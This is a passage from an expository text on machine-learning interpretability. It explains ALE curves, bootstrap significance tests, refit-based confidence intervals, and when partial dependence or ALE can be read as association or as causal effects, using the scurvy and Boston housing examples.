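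By this rule, neither type of school had a meaningful effect, and neither did the random numbers. Socioeconomic status mattered mainly at the extremes. The intervals were below the band for the ten schools with the lowest status and above it for six schools near the top. For 127 schools in the middle, they overlapped the band. The intervals show where the effect occurs, which the deviation of 1.06 doesn't.

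Okoli also reports p-values for the effect sizes, and these lead to a different conclusion. The deviation had a p-value of 0.000 for both the type of school and the random numbers. Taken literally, the second p-value means that practically no random feature had as large an average effect as these random numbers. Selection may explain part of this, because Okoli deliberately chose a random seed that produced interesting results. Another possible cause is that the reported deviation is an average over 100 retrained models. Noise in each model's curve increases its absolute heights, and averaging the deviations doesn't remove the increase. If the comparison features come from single fits, they would have smaller deviations. Whatever the cause, the bootstrap intervals are the safer guide in this example.

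All of these measures describe the main effect, so they would rank the working-day feature in the bicycle data low. Interactions can affect ALE values, as in the parabola for f = x₁x₂ with correlated features, although the documentation for ale states that they don't.

The tests also take much longer to compute than an ALE curve, which requires no retraining. A full analysis of a small dataset involves retraining the model 100 times for the intervals and 1,000 times for the band. The random features are still a lenient comparison, because they are unrelated to everything else in the data. A useless feature that is correlated with influential ones, like the one in Strobl and colleagues' simulation, could have an effect well outside a band based on independent random numbers.

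## What do these explanations say about the world, as opposed to the model?

The significance tests in *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* look beyond the trained model, because they ask whether a feature is really related to the outcome. A reader can take a rising ALE curve as any of three claims:

- **Model:** the predictions rise with the feature.
- **Association:** outcomes tend to be higher where the feature is higher.
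- **Causation:** raising the feature would raise the outcome.

ALE, partial dependence, permutation importance and SHAP all describe the model directly. But a curve can describe the model accurately and still misrepresent how a feature is associated with the outcome. If the model is f = x and the outcome is pure noise, for example, the curve rises with x even though x and the outcome are unrelated. Claims about association and causation therefore need further assumptions.

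### A true curve for the estimate to match

A curve can only be right or wrong about the population if there is a true curve to compare it with. *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2023) defines a true curve for partial dependence and a true score for permutation importance. It does this by applying the usual formulas to the true function E[Y | X = x], the average outcome among observations with feature values x, instead of to the trained model. It then treats the model's curve and score as estimates of the true ones.

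With marginal sampling, the true curve may not exist, because there is no average outcome for combinations of feature values that never occur. ALE largely avoids this problem because its true curve depends only on the slopes of the true function where there are data.

*Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) defines ALE on the true function in the same way. The model f = x₁x₂ with standard normal features is a simple example of the misattribution in the paper's title. If the features are uncorrelated among one hospital's patients and have a correlation of 0.5 among another's, the true ALE curve for x₁ is flat at the first hospital and a parabola at the second. An analyst could wrongly conclude that the outcome depends on x₁ differently at the two hospitals, although only the correlation differs.

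### Why the model needs refitting

A model trained on different patients would produce a different curve. To measure this variation, Molnar and colleagues retrain the model m times on resampled data and average the m curves. They estimate the variance of the average curve at each point as

(1/m + c) · s²,

where s² is the variance of the m heights at that point. With new data for every refit, c would be zero. Resampled datasets overlap, so the refitted models resemble one another too closely, and s²/m understates the uncertainty. As a rough correction, Molnar and colleagues set c to the number of test observations divided by the number of training observations. With 15 refits that each use 63.2 per cent of the data for training, c is 0.58, which makes the confidence intervals about three times as wide.

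They tested the correction on 1,000 simulated observations, with the outcome x₁ − x₂ plus noise, and refitted the model on bootstrap samples. The table shows how often nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the average curve or score that the learning algorithm would produce over many training samples.

| Model | Partial dependence, uncorrected | Partial dependence, corrected | Permutation importance, uncorrected | Permutation importance, corrected |
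|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 41% | 89% | 25% | 68% |
| Random forest | 38% | 87% | 42% | 90% |
| Decision tree | 57% | 96% | 42% | 90% |

More refits make coverage worse, because they keep shrinking the estimated variance although the data contain no more information. Molnar and colleagues recommend about 15 refits.

Even a perfect interval of this kind would describe the learning algorithm's average result, which can differ from the truth. If the algorithm recovers the true function on average, its partial dependence curves are also right on average. Molnar and colleagues prove the same for permutation importance with squared error, but only under conditional sampling. Marginal sampling can move observations to places where the refitted models disagree more, and the extra error inflates the score. Many algorithms are also biased by design, including the lasso, which adds some bias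 to reduce variance.

Refitting changed the conclusions in an analysis of heart disease in 918 patients. Cholesterol ranked second by conditional permutation importance in a single random forest, but sex and an exercise electrocardiogram measurement ranked above it when importance was averaged over 15 refits. Only two features, the slope of a segment of the electrocardiogram and the type of chest pain, had intervals that excluded zero. Predicted risk rose with age in both analyses, but a bump around age 50 was smoother after refitting, so it was partly an artifact of the single forest.

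The age curve in this analysis was an M plot. An M plot of the true function shows the average outcome among people of each age, so it suits a claim about association.

### What a nonzero score establishes

A feature can be associated with the outcome in several senses. Suppose the outcome equals x₁, and x₂ is a noisy copy of x₁. Then x₂ helps predict the outcome on its own but adds nothing once x₁ is known. Ewald and colleagues therefore distinguish association on its own, association given all the other features, and association given a chosen set of them. They prove which of these a nonzero importance score establishes.

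| Nonzero score | Association it establishes | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | On its own | The feature is independent of the others among observations with the same outcome |
| Fall in error when a model uses only this feature instead of none | On its own | Both models are optimal |
| Conditional permutation importance | Given all other features | None beyond correct conditional sampling |
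| Rise in error after removing the feature and retraining | Given all other features | Both models are optimal |
| Relative feature importance, which shuffles the feature but keeps its relationship with a chosen set | Given the chosen set | The feature is independent of the remaining features, given the chosen set and the outcome |

Ewald and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to be certain that a model is optimal, meaning that it has the lowest possible expected loss. A score of zero is even harder to interpret, because it rules out an association only when the model is optimal under cross-entropy, a loss function for predicted probabilities. For permutation importance, this conclusion also requires further independence assumptions.

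One of their simulations shows that permutation importance can be misleading even when the model is very accurate. The outcome depended on x₄ and x₅ and was independent of x₁ and its near-copy x₂. Ewald and colleagues trained a linear model with interactions on 7,000 observations, and it explained 99.7 per cent of the variation in the outcome on new data. The model had learned the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, which, like the model f = x₁ − x₂ discussed earlier, cancels out on real data but not after shuffling. Shuffling x₁ raises the squared error by 2 × 0.36² = 0.26, about 25 times the model's original error of 0.01. Permutation importance therefore marked both x₁ and x₂ as relevant.

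ALE would not have prevented this mistake. The term adds 0.36 to the slope of the ALE curve for x₁, which is correct for the model but doesn't reflect any association in the data. Conditional permutation would have avoided it by giving x₁ a score close to zero.

Ewald and colleagues give no such rules for SHAP or for scores based on the variance of an effect curve, because neither uses the true outcomes. The ALE-based scores in the previous section don't use them either. All of these scores can support a claim about association only to the extent that the model matches the true function. Ewald and colleagues point out that a direct statistical test of independence may be simpler than any importance score for someone who only wants to know whether a feature is associated with the outcome.

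### Boiled citrus juice

An association doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the feature. Zhu and Apley illustrate this with an example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's 2018 book on causation. If a model predicts scurvy in sailors from their citrus consumption alone, people could conclude that citrus itself prevents the disease. But giving sailors boiled citrus juice did not prevent it, because boiling degrades vitamin C, which the model did not include.

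Zhu and Apley suggest that measuring vitamin C and adding it to the model would probably have led to a better understanding of the causes. Readers would still need to interpret the curve for citrus carefully, for example if citrus prevents scurvy only through its vitamin C and nothing else links citrus consumption to scurvy.

| Features in the model | ALE curve for citrus | What it suggests about fresh citrus | What it suggests about boiled juice |
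|---|---|---|---|
| Citrus | Falls | It prevents scurvy (correct) | It prevents scurvy (wrong) |
| Citrus and vitamin C | Flat | It is useless (wrong) | It is useless (correct) |

In the larger model, the ALE curve shows what happens when citrus consumption rises and vitamin C stays the same, as roughly happens when people drink boiled juice. Partial dependence would also be flat, and marginal SHAP and permutation importance would both be zero. These methods show only the direct effect of citrus, the part that doesn't pass through other features in the model. Zhu and Apley state that they want to measure direct effects, and they suggest follow-up studies to find out whether other features influence the ones with large direct effects.

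### When partial dependence shows a causal effect

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that partial dependence has the same formula as a standard method of causal inference, Pearl's back-door adjustment:

E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] = ∫ p₂(x₂) E[Y | X₁ = x₁, X₂ = x₂] dx₂.

The left-hand side is the average outcome if someone set the feature to x₁ for the whole population. The right-hand side is the partial dependence curve of the true function. Pearl's formula is valid under two conditions:

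1. The feature does not cause any of the other features in the model, directly or indirectly.
2. The other features block every back-door path, which is a chain of causal links that connects the feature to the outcome and starts with an arrow into the feature. Roughly, the model must account for all common causes of the feature and the outcome.

The larger scurvy model fails the first condition, since eating citrus raises vitamin C. Unmeasured common causes would violate the second. Adding features isn't always safer, because adjusting for a common effect of two variables can create an association between them.

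The analyst therefore needs a good predictive model, a suitable plot and knowledge of the causal structure. That knowledge has to come from outside the model and the data. The data must also include observations at the relevant combinations of features, a requirement known as positivity.

Zhao and Hastie tried this approach on house prices in 506 areas of Boston. They assumed that air pollution doesn't cause any of the other features, such as crime or the age of the houses, and that these features account for all common causes of pollution and price. For three types of tree-based model, the partial dependence curves were mostly flat until pollution reached a high level, where predicted prices dropped. Under the two assumptions, the curves estimate the causal effect of pollution on price, but Zhao and Hastie caution that the drop could come from a common cause missing from the data.

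The distance to the city's employment centres gave a different result. Prices tended to be higher further out, but the model's ICE lines fell with distance, with most of the drop very close to the centres. Distance probably affects prices partly through other features, such as crime, so the first condition fails and the ICE lines show only the direct effect. Other things being equal, buyers seem willing to pay more to live close to work. Zhao and Hastie argue that the raw data show the total effect here, because none of the other features is likely to cause an area's location. An M plot would then be a better guide to the total effect than partial dependence or ALE.

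They stress that these plots can suggest causal hypotheses but can't replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

### Conditions for ALE

Qingyuan Zhao later gave comparable conditions for ALE in a talk on Apley and Zhu's paper. For a feature that is either 0 or 1, Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, writes the ALE difference as

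E[f(1, X₂) − f(0, X₂) | X₁ = 0].

This is also the formula for the natural direct effect, which is the average change in the outcome if X₁ went from 0 to 1 while the other features kept the values they would have had at X₁ = 0. For a continuous feature, ALE adds up such direct effects over small steps. This causal reading requires three main assumptions, which the larger scurvy model can illustrate.

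| No unmeasured common cause of | What would violate this |
|---|---|
| Citrus and vitamin C | Officers get more citrus and also more fresh vegetables |
| Citrus and scurvy | Officers get more citrus and have other advantages that protect them from scurvy |
| Vitamin C and scurvy | Illness reduces a sailor's appetite and also makes scurvy more likely |

If we want to explain only the model's predictions, the assumptions about scurvy hold automatically, because the predictions depend only on the model's inputs. The assumption about citrus and vitamin C can still fail. The formula would then correctly describe how the model responds for sailors who had no citrus, but those sailors might not represent the whole crew.

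Zhao also shows why the data alone can't settle such questions. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 1 or −1 at random, independently of each other, and let the model predict x₂. If x₁ plays no part in producing x₂, changing x₁ has no effect on the prediction. But if x₂ is produced by multiplying x₁ by a hidden random sign, changing x₁ reverses the prediction. The data and the model are identical in both cases, so we can tell them apart only if we know how x₂ arises.

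*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) builds this knowledge into the plot. It proves that partial dependence shows natural direct effects on the model's output, and it adds a total dependence plot, in which changing one feature also changes the others as a causal model predicts. In the scurvy example, vitamin C would rise with citrus and the curve would fall. *Counterfactual explanability of black-box prediction models* (Gao and Zhao, 2025) also argues that most explanation tools show associations instead of causes, and proposes a causal measure.

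Adding up local slopes, much as ALE does, may also help estimate causal effects where positivity fails. *Nonparametric Inference on Dose-Response Curves Without the Positivity Condition* (2024) estimates the slope of a causal curve locally and then integrates it. The shape of an ALE curve matches the population-wide causal curve if the model is correct, Pearl's two conditions hold and the feature has no interactions. With interactions, the two curves can differ.

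Recent applied work uses ALE on causal estimates. *Consumption Stimulus with Digital Coupons* (2025) first estimates how much coupons affect different people, then draws ALE curves to show how this effect varies with their characteristics. It interprets a curve's slope as the local causal effect of a characteristic on how well the coupons work, assuming that unobserved characteristics that also matter are uncorrelated with it. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) also notes that ALE gains an additional meaning when it breaks down a causal estimate. If the estimated effects are sound, such a curve can help decide who should get a coupon even without the assumption about unobserved characteristics. The assumption matters when predicting whether changing the characteristic itself would make the coupons work better.
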